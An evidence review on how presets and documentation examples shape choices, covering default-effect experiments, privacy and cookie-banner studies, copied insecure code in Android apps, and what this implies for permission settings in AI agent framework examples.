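Self-serving motives don't always weaken a default, though. Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, asked 817 people to imagine a landlord who offered 14 energy-saving upgrades for an apartment. Some read that the landlord wanted to help the environment, others that he wanted a tax break. People chose fewer upgrades when he wanted the tax break, but the default had about the same effect whatever his motive. Across all groups, people took 11.2 upgrades when the upgrades were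 included by default and 5.5 when they had to add them.

The two sets of results may differ because people were making different kinds of decisions. The card game had a correct answer, and the default was useful only as a clue to it. Choosing apartment upgrades is largely a matter of taste, and the default could also change which features people thought about first. Permissions involve both kinds of decision, since some settings are plainly unsafe for a given task while others depend on how much risk and interruption a user will accept.

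People who know more about a decision have less need for advice. In every version of the card game, well-informed people almost always rejected a default that conflicted with their own information. Altmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which a default had no effect on whether environmental economists paid to offset carbon emissions, and another in which product defaults had more influence on customers who rated their knowledge of the products as low. They also cite a study in which savings defaults had essentially no effect on people with firm plans for spending the money.

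Strong preferences may also explain why defaults are less effective in environmental decisions. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, a Behavioral Scientist article by the researchers who conducted the 2019 meta-analysis, points out that people tend to care deeply about the environment and to disagree about it, so many will reject a default that doesn't suit them.

*Retirement Drawdown Defaults*, a survey experiment in the Netherlands and Australia, asked whether people treated the government's minimum pension withdrawals as advice. People with little money or little understanding of pensions were more likely to consider this implied endorsement important, while overconfident people considered it less important and were prone to poor choices.

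### What happens when people know about the preset

If people follow a preset because they think somebody recommends it, telling them that nobody does should weaken its effect. *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested this with advance directives, forms on which people state what medical care they want if they become too ill to decide. The participants were Carnegie Mellon University alumni and New York Times readers, and the directives were hypothetical. For five treatments, such as dialysis and a feeding tube, the form had an answer already ticked that favoured either prolonging life or avoiding discomfort.

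Some participants learned before filling in the form that it would contain ticked answers, and that another group would get the opposite ones. They could hardly take the ticks as a recommendation. Others learned this only afterwards. Averaged over the five treatments, these shares chose comfort:

| When participants learned about the defaults | Comfort default | Prolong-life default | Difference |
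|---|---|---|---|
| After choosing | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| Before choosing | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |

The warning seems to have weakened the effect, but the ticks still influenced people who knew they were arbitrary. With the warning, the effect was statistically significant for the average and for dialysis, but not for any of the other four treatments. On a more general question about the goal of their care, more than 75% of participants in every group preferred comfort, and the defaults made no difference. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that these highly educated participants may have had firmer views on that question than the patients in an earlier study, where defaults had a large effect.

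All participants then completed the directive a second time, with nothing preselected. Among those who had just learned about the defaults, the two groups still differed by 11 points. Both groups had to enter a new answer, so the effort of changing an answer could explain little of this difference. The first form may have changed how people thought about the treatments, or they may have wanted to be consistent or to avoid thinking about the question again.

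Steffel and colleagues instead told people that the default was meant to influence them. In one of their experiments, students offered free hot chocolate got whipped cream either by default or only on request. Without the notice, 100% took cream when it was the default and 6% when they had to ask for it. With the notice, the figures were 90% and 2%. When the researchers pooled four of their other experiments, they found large default effects both with disclosure (d = 1.29) and without it (d = 1.16), and the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

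Participants did notice the disclosures. They considered the landlord more ethical, and were more willing to deal with him again, when he explained the default's effect before they chose rather than afterwards. When a landlord offered premium upgrades that mainly benefited his business, disclosure also led people to choose fewer. But the number fell whether or not the upgrades were the default, so the default's effect on their choices stayed about the same.

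Asking people to write a brief note on why they might prefer the standard or upgraded version of each item did reduce the gap. People who only read the disclosure chose 8.5 upgrades when these were the default and 4.1 when they weren't. Those given the writing task chose 7.7 and 5.3. Making people wait at least a minute before choosing had no such effect. Steffel and colleagues conclude that people need help comparing the options, because a default draws their attention to reasons for keeping it even when they know its purpose.

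Lemken reviewed 61 studies of defaults and concluded that transparent defaults work about as well as undisclosed ones. A general warning about the influence of examples would therefore probably do little to protect users of agent frameworks.

A note such as "for demonstration only" is more specific because it states that the example is not a recommendation. The closest parallels are Loewenstein and colleagues' warning and the donation amounts picked at random. They suggest that such a note would probably weaken the example's effect without eliminating it. None of these experiments tested a note beside sample code. The ticks were already on the form, whereas a reader who takes the note seriously can choose not to copy the example. But readers who want a working program may copy it anyway, and the note doesn't tell them which permission to use instead.

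### Reading framework examples as advice

None of the experiments involved developers or permissions, so applying them to framework documentation requires inference. Several conditions that favour implied endorsement do seem to be present, however. The people who write the documentation know the product, while a new user, even an experienced programmer, may not know what a permission covers or which value they want. Users also have less obvious reason to suspect the vendor's motives, because a broad permission doesn't cost them money the way an expensive upgrade does.

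The writers may not be recommending anything, however. A writer who mainly wants a quickstart to run the first time might skip approvals whether or not that would be wise in a real project. The permissive value would then be about equally likely to appear in either case, so users could learn almost nothing about safety from the example. The writer would be like the setter in the card game who picks red regardless of the clue, though without meaning to mislead anyone.

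Readers usually can't tell which aim produced a particular line, so they are in roughly the same position as people in the mixed version of the card game. Some examples do reflect a deliberate choice. OpenAI's MCP quickstart, for instance, gives a reason for skipping approvals, so its setting is informative, but only about the server in the example. A developer who connects a different server could still feel that OpenAI had endorsed the setting.

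The built-in default should also read as an endorsement, since the same company chose it, and in the OpenAI case it conflicts with the example. A reader who sees both might reasonably give more weight to the default, which has to suit many kinds of project. But the example is on the page, and someone who pastes it may never see how the API behaves without that line. If the finding from the replication of McKenzie and colleagues' experiments carries over, an example that lets the agent act would also look more like a recommendation than a default that makes it wait.

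If implied endorsement matters, the same permission line should have more influence in a vendor's official guide than in a stranger's blog post, at least among readers who trust the vendor. It should also influence some developers who read the guide but write their own configuration instead of pasting the code. Inertia alone wouldn't explain either effect, because it begins only once the line is in the user's file.

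## What have privacy settings shown about defaults?

Privacy settings resemble agent permissions more closely than pension plans or search engines do. They determine who may see or use someone's information, and people usually deal with them while trying to do something else. Researchers have tested presets on real privacy decisions, including some that people made during ordinary browsing.

### The preset and the wording

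A company that asks for consent chooses both a preset answer and a form of words, and the two tend to change together. An opt-in form typically has an empty box next to "Notify me", while an opt-out form has an empty box next to "Do NOT notify me". Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, tested the preset and the wording separately by asking members of an online panel whether they wanted to hear about more health surveys. In the first experiment, 277 people each saw one of four tick-box questions. In the second, 235 people had Yes and No buttons, sometimes with neither selected. These shares agreed to further contact:

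| Question | Preset: no contact | No preset | Preset: contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick box, "Notify me" | 48.2% | not tested | 73.8% |
| Tick box, "Do NOT notify me" | 69.2% | not tested | 96.3% |
| Buttons, "Notify me" | 59.9% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| Buttons, "Do NOT notify me" | 44.2% | 70.8% | 76.9% |

Changing the preset from no contact to contact raised consent by 26 to 33 percentage points, whatever the wording. With the same preset, the wording "Do NOT notify me" raised consent by 21 to 23 points with a tick box but lowered it by 12 to 18 points with buttons.

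The groups with no preset had to answer before they could finish, and they agreed to be contacted almost as often as people whose preset was contact. So most of the default effect seems to have come from the no-contact preset, which deterred people who would have agreed if they had to choose. However, the panel members had already volunteered for surveys, and other people might lean toward saying no.

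In *Defaults versus framing* (2023), Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,920 Americans and found no overall default effect. Consent to contact was 61.1% when the preset was no contact and 60.5% when it was contact. The wording had a very large effect, with 91.7% consenting under "Notify me" and 28.9% under "Do NOT notify me".

Many people may have missed the word "NOT". The question just above the buttons was whether they would be interested in hearing about other surveys, and about seven in ten people who saw the negative wording clicked Yes, which meant no contact. In another version, about information on organ donation, most people clicked No under both wordings. Consent in that version was 50.2% with an opt-out preset and 37.3% with an opt-in one, so the preset may have mattered, but the paper's abstract and results section are inconsistent about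 whether this counts as a default effect.

The same team did reproduce a well-known default effect on willingness to donate organs, but the effect was 11 percentage points instead of the original 40. Johnson and colleagues had only about 40 people in each group of their second experiment, so their figures are better evidence that a preset can affect choices than of how large the effect usually is.

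People's starting point can also affect how much they seem to value privacy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Acquisti and colleagues (2013), who gave mall shoppers one of two gift cards and then offered to swap it for the other. One was an anonymous $10 card, and the other was a $12 card whose purchases would be linked to the shopper's name. Of those who started with the anonymous card, 52.1% kept it, while only 9.7% of those who started with the tracked card gave up $2 for anonymity. The researchers offered the swap directly, so forgetting or not knowing how to switch can't explain the gap.

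### Cookie banners

Websites store small files called cookies in visitors' browsers, and some cookies let advertisers follow people from one site to another. European law generally requires sites to get consent for cookies they don't strictly need, which is why so many show a consent banner.

In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz and colleagues (2019) ran three experiments with a total of 82,890 visitors to a German-language shopping site. The second compared nine cookie banners, each shown to about 4,000 people. Some banners listed types of cookies, such as analytics and marketing, or the companies behind them, with a tick box for each. When all the boxes were already ticked, about 30% of phone users and 10% of desktop users accepted everything. When the optional boxes were empty, fewer than 0.1% did, although 1% to 4% allowed at least one item.

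Later work quotes a much larger contrast from this experiment, 83.55% acceptance against 0.16%. Those figures cover only visitors who submitted a choice on the banner that listed types of cookies, not the many who ignored it. Similar numbers of visitors submitted each version (1,380 and 1,239), and the great majority in both groups left the boxes as they found them.

Utz and colleagues also obtained records from Cookiebot, which supplies cookie banners to websites. Across about 2,000 sites, 98.84% of users who made a choice accepted when all the boxes were pre-ticked, compared with 5.59% when none were. The sites' owners chose the presets, so some of this gap may come from differences between the sites and their visitors.

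Button design had a smaller effect. When a banner's only option was "Accept", showing it as a highlighted button instead of a plain text link raised the share of users who clicked it from 39.2% to 50.8% on phones and from 21.1% to 26.9% on desktops.

Nouwens and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, tested what happens when refusing takes an extra click. They gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that showed consent pop-ups on the websites they normally visited. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page, so that people had to look for it under "more options", raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Participants went past the first page in 6.9% of cases. 
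Later, 25 of them said their answers hadn't matched their ideal settings, and they most often blamed the interface. Each person answered many pop-ups, but the sample was very small, and most participants were young and highly educated.

*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) reports a larger experiment that found a smaller effect on consent. In it, 563 American users saw randomly chosen banners, first on 20 assigned websites and then during a week of their own browsing. Hiding the reject option raised acceptance by 8 percentage points on the assigned sites and by 5 points in ordinary browsing. Rejection fell further, by 18 and 9 points, because some people closed the banner or opened the settings instead of accepting. Hiding the accept option reduced acceptance by 46 and 43 points. Changing the order or colour of the buttons moved acceptance by less than 4 points.

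Farronato and colleagues also found that many users misunderstood the default. When the banner showed all the options equally, users closed it without picking one 22% of the time in ordinary browsing. On most American sites, closing the banner means accepting all cookies, but 52.2% of participants believed it meant rejecting them. Those who closed the banner with that belief ended up with the default because they misunderstood it, more than through inertia or implied endorsement.

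Habit also complicates the evidence. In an earlier study described in *Senseful Consense* (2026), 68% of users ignored or closed the banner, 25.4% accepted everything, 5.3% rejected everything and 0.4% opened the detailed settings. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) cites a warning that many people in banner experiments have learned to click "accept" without thinking, because so many real banners offer no proper choice. This habit makes high acceptance rates hard to interpret, but it doesn't explain why people randomly given different banners behaved differently.

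### Settings that stay in place for years

A social media profile can keep the same privacy settings for a decade. In 2005, Gross and Acquisti examined more than 4,000 Facebook profiles and found that only 0.06% of users had limited their profile to friends. Lowens, Scarnecchia and colleagues (2025) cited that finding in *Misalignments and Demographic Differences in Expected and Actual Privacy Settings on Facebook* and examined whether users now know their settings. They collected 18 settings directly from the accounts of 195 American users and asked each person what they expected each setting to be.

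Every participant was wrong or unsure about at least one setting, and the average was almost six. Participants often thought their accounts were more private than they were. For instance, many expected that nobody else could look them up by email address or phone number, but Facebook's default let everyone do so. The results are good evidence of misunderstanding, but they don't show how much of it the defaults caused, because Lowens and colleagues couldn't tell who had changed a setting or which default applied when each person joined.

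Charnsethikul, Zunquti and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Social Media Privacy*, surveyed 541 users of six platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn. They showed people each setting and its default, then asked whether they would prefer something more or less private. Ninety-two percent of participants wanted more privacy than the default gave them on at least one setting, 80% had never seen at least one of the settings, and 79% found at least one hard to locate. Participants only had to state a preference, however, and the gift-card experiment suggests that fewer people would give something up for more privacy.

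The payment app Venmo shows how much a permissive default can expose. According to USC Viterbi's *Click Here for Confusion* (2025), Venmo made payments public by default, and researchers who analysed 389 million transactions over eight years found that more than 40 million contained sensitive information, such as health conditions or passwords. Nearly 8.5 million users were affected. It seems unlikely that anyone would choose to publish a password, though some of these users may have wanted their payments to be public.

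*Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026), from the UK's communications regulator Ofcom, reports an earlier trial in which adults used a mock video platform with two content settings. When the preset was "All content types", 15% switched to "Reduced sensitive content". With no preset, 24% chose the reduced setting, and when it was preselected, 42% kept it. The difference between the two presets was 27 points, which matches the average in the 2019 meta-analysis of default studies. Even so, most adults who started with the reduced setting switched away from it.

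Ofcom's newer trial, with 8,918 adults and children, covered location sharing, direct messages and suggestions for expanding a user's network. In every age group, most participants kept the protective presets. But everyone who reviewed these settings saw them preset to the most protective level, so the trial can't show how many would have chosen that level anyway, and people strongly supported such presets in an accompanying survey. Ofcom also warns that mock platforms can't fully reproduce pressures such as peer influence.

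### Tracking prompts and AI training

Until 2021, iPhone apps could track people across other companies' apps and websites unless the user turned this off. Since then, Apple has required each app to ask first. Farronato and colleagues cite an industry figure of about 44% consent to tracking in 2024. In their own experiment, 61% to 65% accepted cookies on a neutral banner. They suspect that Apple's wording discourages consent, and that people consider some phone data, such as location, more sensitive than web browsing.

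If the industry figure is right, most people refused tracking that apps had previously been free to do unless the user objected. Measuring the effect of the old default would also require knowing how many people had turned tracking off before 2021. Apple also replaced the preset with a question in its own words, so the wording may have contributed to the result. But *Personalizing Smart Home Privacy Protection With Individuals' Regulatory Focus* (Ghaiumy Anaraky, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment that found no difference between messages about the benefits of allowing tracking and messages about the drawbacks of refusing it.

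*Reconsidering Privacy Choices* tests how presets affect people's decisions about whether to log in, which would link their sensitive answers to their personal information. Fewer participants chose to log in when the preset was not to, or when there was no preset and they had to make an active choice, than when the preset was to log in. The preset's effect grew stronger with repeated exposure, although the researchers had expected practice to make people less susceptible to it.

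AI companies also choose a preset when they ask to train models on users' conversations. In 2025, Anthropic asked consumer users to decide through a notice whose switch was already set to allow training. OpenAI's consumer version of ChatGPT also allowed training unless the user turned it off. These cases show which presets the companies chose, but not how much the presets affected users' decisions. To measure that, a company would need to randomly assign different presets to new accounts and compare how many users ended up allowing training.

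### Data protection by default

Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires organisations to process, by default, only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This applies to how much data they collect, how extensively they use it, how long they keep it and who can access it. They also can't make someone's data available to an unlimited number of people unless that person does something to allow it. Users can still choose to share more than the default allows. The rule is similar to least privilege, with a purpose in place of a task.

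According to recital 32, part of the GDPR's explanatory text, silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes don't count as consent. In the 2019 Planet49 case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box was not valid consent to cookies. *Cookiescanner* (2023) reports that Google was fined €150 million because its option to refuse appeared only after users had clicked another button. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) notes that the EU's later Digital Services Act explicitly restricts "dark patterns", interfaces that trick or mislead people into a choice.

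Some websites still didn't comply with the GDPR more than a year after it took effect. In September 2019, Nouwens and colleagues checked the consent banners on 680 popular British websites. They found that 56.2% had pre-ticked optional boxes, and only 11.8% met three basic conditions: an explicit act of consent, no pre-ticked boxes, and a way to refuse that was as easy as accepting.

Regulators have also pushed for protective defaults for children. Verian's *Adults and Under 18s Trial*, the technical report for an Ofcom experiment, says the regulator's codes recommend default safety settings for child users. LSE's *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change* cites 128 child safety and privacy changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat made because of regulation between 2017 and 2024, many of them to defaults. 5Rights Foundation's *Regulation is making digital spaces safer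 for children* says the large platforms have since moved towards optional tools, such as parental controls, that families have to set up themselves. These reports don't measure how many children kept the new settings.

A protective default may not suit most people best. Farronato and colleagues used their results to estimate how well different policies would serve American users, counting both privacy and the time banners take. Among policies that ask on every site, the best was a plain banner that showed all the options and treated closing it as acceptance, because most users were willing to accept cookies. Letting people choose once in their browser was worth about $3.70 more per user per week, mainly because it saved time. The estimate excludes effects on other people, such as what a company can infer about someone from their friends' data.

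### What carries over to agent permissions

With both privacy settings and agent permissions, the benefit of a loose setting is immediate, while any harm would come later and is hard to foresee. A visitor who accepts cookies gets to the page, and a developer who turns off approvals gets a program that runs. People might accept a preset under these conditions without having a firm view of it, so the privacy evidence makes it more plausible that a permission in an example could influence developers.

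The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over, because an example does nothing until a developer copies it. Visitors to the German shopping site accepted the ticked boxes by pressing a single button. Running a ready-made template is fairly similar, but pasting code from documentation gives the developer another chance to read the line and change it. However, a developer who wants a working program may have little interest in the permission that comes with it. Similarly, of the 61 people who told Utz and colleagues why they had clicked the cookie banner, 44 said that it annoyed them and only 11 wanted to protect their privacy.

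The experiments on hidden buttons may also apply to options that an example leaves out. OpenAI's MCP quickstart shows `require_approval` set to `"never"`, and the option to exempt only certain tools from approval appears later in the guide. If developers behave at all like people with cookie banners, fewer will use the narrower option than if it were in the first block of code. The effect could be smaller, though, because developers probably have more reason to keep reading than someone who just wants to see a web page.

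A developer who deletes a permission line needs to know what the framework will do without it, just as someone who closes a banner needs to know whether the site will track them. In Docker's agent runner, for example, if the mode is left unset, the configuration's author can end up choosing it. A developer who assumed that an unset mode was always cautious would make much the same mistake as half of Farronato and colleagues' participants.

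Most of the privacy research concerns people deciding about their own data, whereas developers often choose permissions for an agent that will handle other people's. Customers whose records the agent can read may never see the setting. Deciding for other people could make developers more careful, since they have professional and legal duties, or less careful, since somebody else would suffer most of the harm. None of the experiments above tests which is more likely. Under the GDPR, a company that copied the setting from a vendor's example would probably still be responsible for it, because Article 25 applies to whoever decides why and how to process the data.

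Tight settings also inconvenience users to different degrees. A user who keeps their location private on a mock social network loses very little, so Ofcom's high retention rates are probably a poor guide to whether developers would keep a cautious permission. An agent with narrow permissions may stop mid-task and wait for an answer. This makes it more like a website that has to ask before it can track someone, where the cautious default lasts only until the person agrees to something else. Claude Code's approval prompts repeatedly give users the chance to agree, and one option is "don't ask again".

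## Did developers copy permissions and insecure settings from examples before AI agents?

Programmers copied code from manuals and forums long before AI agents existed. Security researchers have looked for that code in finished apps and run experiments that changed which sources or search results programmers saw.

### Unneeded permissions in Android apps

In 2011, every Android app came with a list of the permissions it requested, such as reading contacts or using the camera. Users saw the list when they installed the app and could only accept all of it or cancel. The developer wrote the list and could easily request more permissions than the app used.

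Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Android Permissions Demystified*, measured how often this happened. They first had to work out which operations required a permission, because Android's documentation listed permission requirements for only 78 methods. They modified Android to record every permission check, ran tests that covered 85% of its programming interface, and found 1,259 methods that required a permission. Their tool, Stowaway, then searched each app for calls to those methods and compared the permissions the app could need with those it requested.

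Stowaway flagged 323 of 900 apps (36%) for requesting at least one unnecessary permission. Felt and colleagues checked another 40 apps by hand and confirmed 39 of the 42 unnecessary permissions the tool had reported in them. Among the flagged apps that Stowaway could fully analyse, 56% had only one extra permission and 94% had four or fewer.

Felt and colleagues concluded that most developers were trying to follow least privilege but misunderstood the system. For instance, of the apps that requested the camera permission without needing it, 81% only opened the phone's own camera app, which already had the permission. Christin and Cranor, who worked on a tool to help developers request fewer permissions, also found that Android made it hard to match permissions to what an app does. Some developers may have asked for too much on purpose, since an app that added permissions later lost automatic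 updates.

Copying was another cause, but Felt and colleagues didn't count how often it occurred. Their example is an app that requested access to the phone's Wi-Fi state to receive a notice when the Wi-Fi changed. The notice didn't require that permission, but the third Google result for the notice was a forum post that said it did. The developer may have followed the post or made the same mistake independently.

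An error in Android's official documentation is better evidence of copying. The documentation named a permission, `ACCESS_COARSE_UPDATES`, that didn't exist, and five of the 900 apps requested it. Several developers are unlikely to have invented the same name, so the requests almost certainly came from the documentation, directly or through someone who had read it. Five apps is a small number, but the error concerned a single method, and Felt and colleagues don't report how many of the apps used it. The share of readers who copied the error is therefore unknown.

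### Insecure code from Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions, often with code that is ready to paste. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) collected the site's security-related code examples for Android and trained a classifier that labelled 1,161 of 3,834 distinct examples, about 30%, as insecure. They then searched 1.3 million free Android apps for matching code and found security-related examples from the site in 15.4% of them. Of those apps, 97.9%, or 196,403, contained at least one insecure example.

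Most of that total comes from one piece of code, which appeared in 180,388 apps. An app normally checks a server's certificate to make sure it has reached the right server, and this code replaces the check with an empty one that accepts any certificate. The other insecure examples together appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4%.

The matches are good evidence that many apps contained the same insecure code, but weaker evidence that their developers copied it from Stack Overflow. Far more apps contained code that appeared in a question (198,347) than code from an answer (40,786), and people who ask questions often post code they already have. Developers may have posted some of it from their own apps, or the app and the post may both contain code from the same tutorial or shared software library.

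Votes on the site were a poor guide to security. Fischer and colleagues found that insecure examples with higher scores and more views had more copies in apps. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) found that insecure posts had higher scores and more views on average than secure ones, and that many posts by trusted users were insecure. A developer who read a high score as a recommendation could easily have chosen the less secure example. But the votes may not have caused the copying, because people both upvote and copy code that works.

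### Experiments with sources of help

In *You Get Where You're Looking for*, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2016) tested how the source of help affects the code people write. The 54 participants, most of them students, worked on four tasks in an unfinished Android app, according to a later article on the experiment (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017). One group could use only Stack Overflow, another only Android's official documentation, a third only two books, and the fourth any of these or the rest of the web. Every task had both secure and insecure solutions, and the instructions didn't ask for security.

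| Source of help | Working solutions | Secure among those |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 (51%) |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 (66%) |
| Books | 37 | 27 (73%) |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 (86%) |

The difference in security between Stack Overflow and the official documentation was statistically significant. But the percentages count only solutions that worked, and people with the official documentation finished 40% of their tasks, compared with 67% for those with Stack Overflow. Each group produced 18 working, secure solutions, but the Stack Overflow group also produced 17 working solutions that were insecure, compared with three from the official documentation group. The experiment can't show whether Stack Overflow led some people away from secure solutions or helped them finish tasks, insecurely, that they would otherwise have failed.

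In one task, participants had to make a button call a customer support number. The app could open the phone's dialler with the number filled in, which needed no permission, or place the call itself, which needed one. Only 22% of participants said afterwards that they had thought about security or privacy during this task, compared with 80% for a task about secure network connections. If developers of agents are similar, many won't think of a permission line as a security decision.

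Participants who could choose their sources looked at more pages of official documentation than of Stack Overflow, but as time ran out they often pasted code from Stack Overflow. Some knew the code was insecure, including one who said "I know this is a very bad idea" and used it anyway. The 14 participants with professional programming experience finished slightly more tasks than the others, but their solutions were no more secure.

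Acar and colleagues surveyed 295 Android developers and found that, of those who had looked up permissions, 41% used the official documentation and 29% used Stack Overflow. Stack Overflow and search engines were more popular for encryption and secure connections. Developers of AI agents might also go to the vendor first for permissions, which would make the vendor's examples more important than those on forums.

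The sources in this experiment differed in much more than their examples. In 2020, Kai Mindermann and Stefan Wagner tested examples more directly by having 76 students write encryption code in Java with or without an example close to the task. Those who had the example did much better, and their code had fewer security bugs. So examples can make code safer or less safe, depending on what they contain.

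### Experiments that changed how examples appeared

Another way to prevent mistakes is to simplify the software that developers use. Acar's team tried this with encryption libraries in a separate experiment. The simplified libraries improved security but led to fewer working programs, and developers then went back to Stack Overflow for examples. Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019) recount that result in *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!*. They decided instead to change how the site presents its examples, after finding that for 99.37% of its insecure encryption examples, the site also had a secure one for the same purpose.

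Their experiment had 27 participants, mostly students, who had an hour for five Java tasks and could get help only from Stack Overflow. The researchers randomly assigned 11 to the ordinary site and 16 to a version with security advice. Both groups could find the same posts, but the second version added:

- a warning around each insecure example, which explained the problem and listed secure alternatives;
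- a green box around recommended examples, with a note that the system had found no common encryption problems in them;
- a reminder that blurred the rest of the page when someone copied insecure code.

These shares of solutions were secure:

| Task | With security advice | Ordinary site |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an encryption method | 86.7% | 81.8% |
| Create a secret key | 84.6% | 40.0% |
| Accept only one server's certificate | 76.9% | 33.3% |
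| Create the random starting value for encryption | 46.2% | lower, not significantly |
| Choose a secure connection protocol | 38.5% | lower, not significantly |

Across all tasks, the group with security advice wrote significantly more secure code, and its code was about as likely to work as the other group's. Fischer and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for the key and certificate tasks, meaning that chance alone would produce such a large difference less than once in a thousand experiments. That seems too low for such small groups. The percentages fit counts of 11 out of 13 against 4 out of 10 for the key, and 10 out of 13 against 3 out of 9 for the certificate. A standard chi-square test on those counts gives much weaker evidence, with p-values of about 0.03 and 0.04.

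The warnings alone didn't stop people from copying insecure code. Both groups copied about 27 insecure examples for every 100 secure ones. But people who got the advice tended to discard the insecure code, probably because of the reminder. They rarely used the lists of alternatives, clicking on them only 22 times in total.

In the advised group, all the insecure solutions to the protocol task came from examples that the site had clearly marked as insecure. In the starting-value task, four insecure solutions used code that the system had recommended by mistake. Those participants may have chosen the code because they trusted the green box, but they might have chosen it even without the box.

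This experiment combined warnings, recommendations and reminders, so it can't show what happens when only the example changes. Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021), in *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security*, came closer to testing that by changing the order of search results. They first collected searches from 192 developers and found that the top three results received 79% of the clicks. They estimated a 23% chance that exactly one of those three led to insecure code on Stack Overflow, and a 9% chance that exactly one led to secure code.

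They then asked other developers to write three short encryption programs, and 218 finished the study. One group, chosen at random, searched with Google's normal ranking. For the rest, the search engine ranked pages with secure code higher and pages with insecure code lower, without warnings or labels. Among the Stack Overflow results that the researchers had classified, 69% of those shown to the first group were insecure, compared with 17% for the second. Insecure pages received 84% of the first group's clicks on classified results and about a third of the second group's.

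Despite this large change in what people saw and clicked, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how secure their programs were overall. The new ranking did seem to help people who searched more. With the new ranking, people who searched more than the median wrote an average of 1.9 secure programs out of three, while those who searched less wrote 1.6. With the normal ranking, the average was about 1.6 however much people searched. This difference in the effect of searching was statistically significant (p < 0.05).

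We would expect that pattern if examples affect security, since people who barely search are unlikely to see the improved results. But participants chose how much to search, and the ranking may have influenced that choice. More people in the group with the new ranking also completed only one working program (19, compared with 9), and those people had searched relatively little. They may have rushed or looked for help elsewhere. The experiment is therefore moderate evidence that changing examples can change the security of code, and it suggests the effect may be much smaller than the change in what people see.

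### Examples that people imitate

Psychologists have found that examples also influence people who produce their own work instead of pasting. In 1991, Jansson and Smith reported experiments in which engineering students and professional designers worked on problems such as designing a spill-proof coffee cup. Some saw an example design first, and their designs shared more of its features, including its flaws. The instructions for the cup prohibited straws, but people who had seen an example with a straw were more likely to include one. Researchers call this design fixation.

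Smith, Ward and Schumacher found a similar effect in 1993 when they asked students to invent toys and imaginary creatures. People who saw examples reused their features, and telling them to make their ideas as different as possible didn't reduce the copying. More specific instructions worked better in experiments that Chrysikou and Weisberg published in 2005. People who saw a flawed example reproduced its flaws, but those who were also told to avoid the flawed features largely didn't.

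Inertia can't explain these results, because the participants started with a blank page. A developer who reads a quickstart and then writes their own configuration does too. If such a developer imitates the example's permission, a note that points out the unsuitable line should help more than a general request to adapt the example. But the designers were supposed to come up with something new, whereas developers often have good reason to copy working code, so they may keep a permission on purpose even when they notice it.

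### Copying first, then inertia

Once a setting is in a file, developers may never look at it again. A 2015 study by Xu and colleagues examined configurations from thousands of customers of a commercial storage system and hundreds of users of open-source server software. Depending on the product, only 6% to 17% of the available settings had been set by most users. In one product, 54% had been set by hardly anyone. Many of the untouched settings may have suited their users, so these figures don't measure inertia directly, but they do show that administrators ignore most of the choices software offers them.

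Some of the unnecessary Android permissions seem to be left over from testing or from older versions of Android. About 5% of the overprivileged apps in Felt and colleagues' study requested permission to use fake locations, which developers normally need only for testing. Another 8% requested location permissions that Android had dropped in 2008, and almost all of these apps ran only on later versions, where the permissions did nothing. The developers may have copied them from old material or kept them from earlier versions of their apps.

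A preset example could therefore work in two stages. First, a developer has to paste the example or write something like it, which is more likely when they want a working program, trust the source or are short of time. The copied value then becomes the current setting, and keeping it requires no action. Developers could keep it for the same reasons people keep pension and search engine defaults: forgetting, procrastination and the effort of working out a better value. A vendor who corrects an example can change what new readers copy, but the old value stays in existing files until somebody edits them.

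The size of the effect depends on both stages. Suppose the example influences only the people who copy it. Then, at any time t after they do so:

example effect = c × (sₜ − bₜ)

Here c is the share of users who copy the example, sₜ is the share of copiers who have the broad permission at time t, and bₜ is the share of copiers who would have had it by then without the example. If 40% of users copy the example and 30% of them would have granted the permission on the first day anyway, the effect on that day is 0.4 × (1 − 0.3), or 28 percentage points. If 90% of the copiers still have the permission after six months, but 60% would have granted it by then anyway, the effect falls to 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.6), or 12 points.

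These hypothetical numbers illustrate that an example's effect could shrink by more than half if developers who didn't copy it catch up later, as in the pension plans, even when nearly everyone who copied the value keeps it. The Android and Stack Overflow studies provide some evidence about copying, and the pension and search engine studies provide some about inertia, but none followed the same developers from reading an example to using the copied setting months later.

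## Do users of agent frameworks copy permissions and leave them unchanged?

Many developers keep their agents' skills and settings in the same public GitHub repository as their code, so researchers can check whether a project's file matches one published elsewhere and whether anyone edited it afterwards. Several studies did this in 2026, but none followed a permission from a published example into a user's file and then over time. The evidence on copying, later editing and broad grants comes from separate measurements.

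### Skills copied from a registry

Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, compared 18,463 skills from skills.sh, a public registry, with 23,199 skills in ordinary GitHub projects. They treated a project's skill as a copy if it had the same name as a registry skill and similar text. Their measure of similarity was:

similarity = 2L ÷ (A + B)

The similarity score is 2L ÷ (A + B), where A and B are the lengths of the two texts in characters and L is the length of the longest series of characters that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Identical texts score 1. If someone adds 100 characters to a 10,000-character skill, the score is 20,000 ÷ 20,100, or about 0.995. Gao and colleagues counted any score of at least 0.1 as reuse. They checked 30 pairs that scored between 0.1 and 0.3 and judged 28 to be copies.

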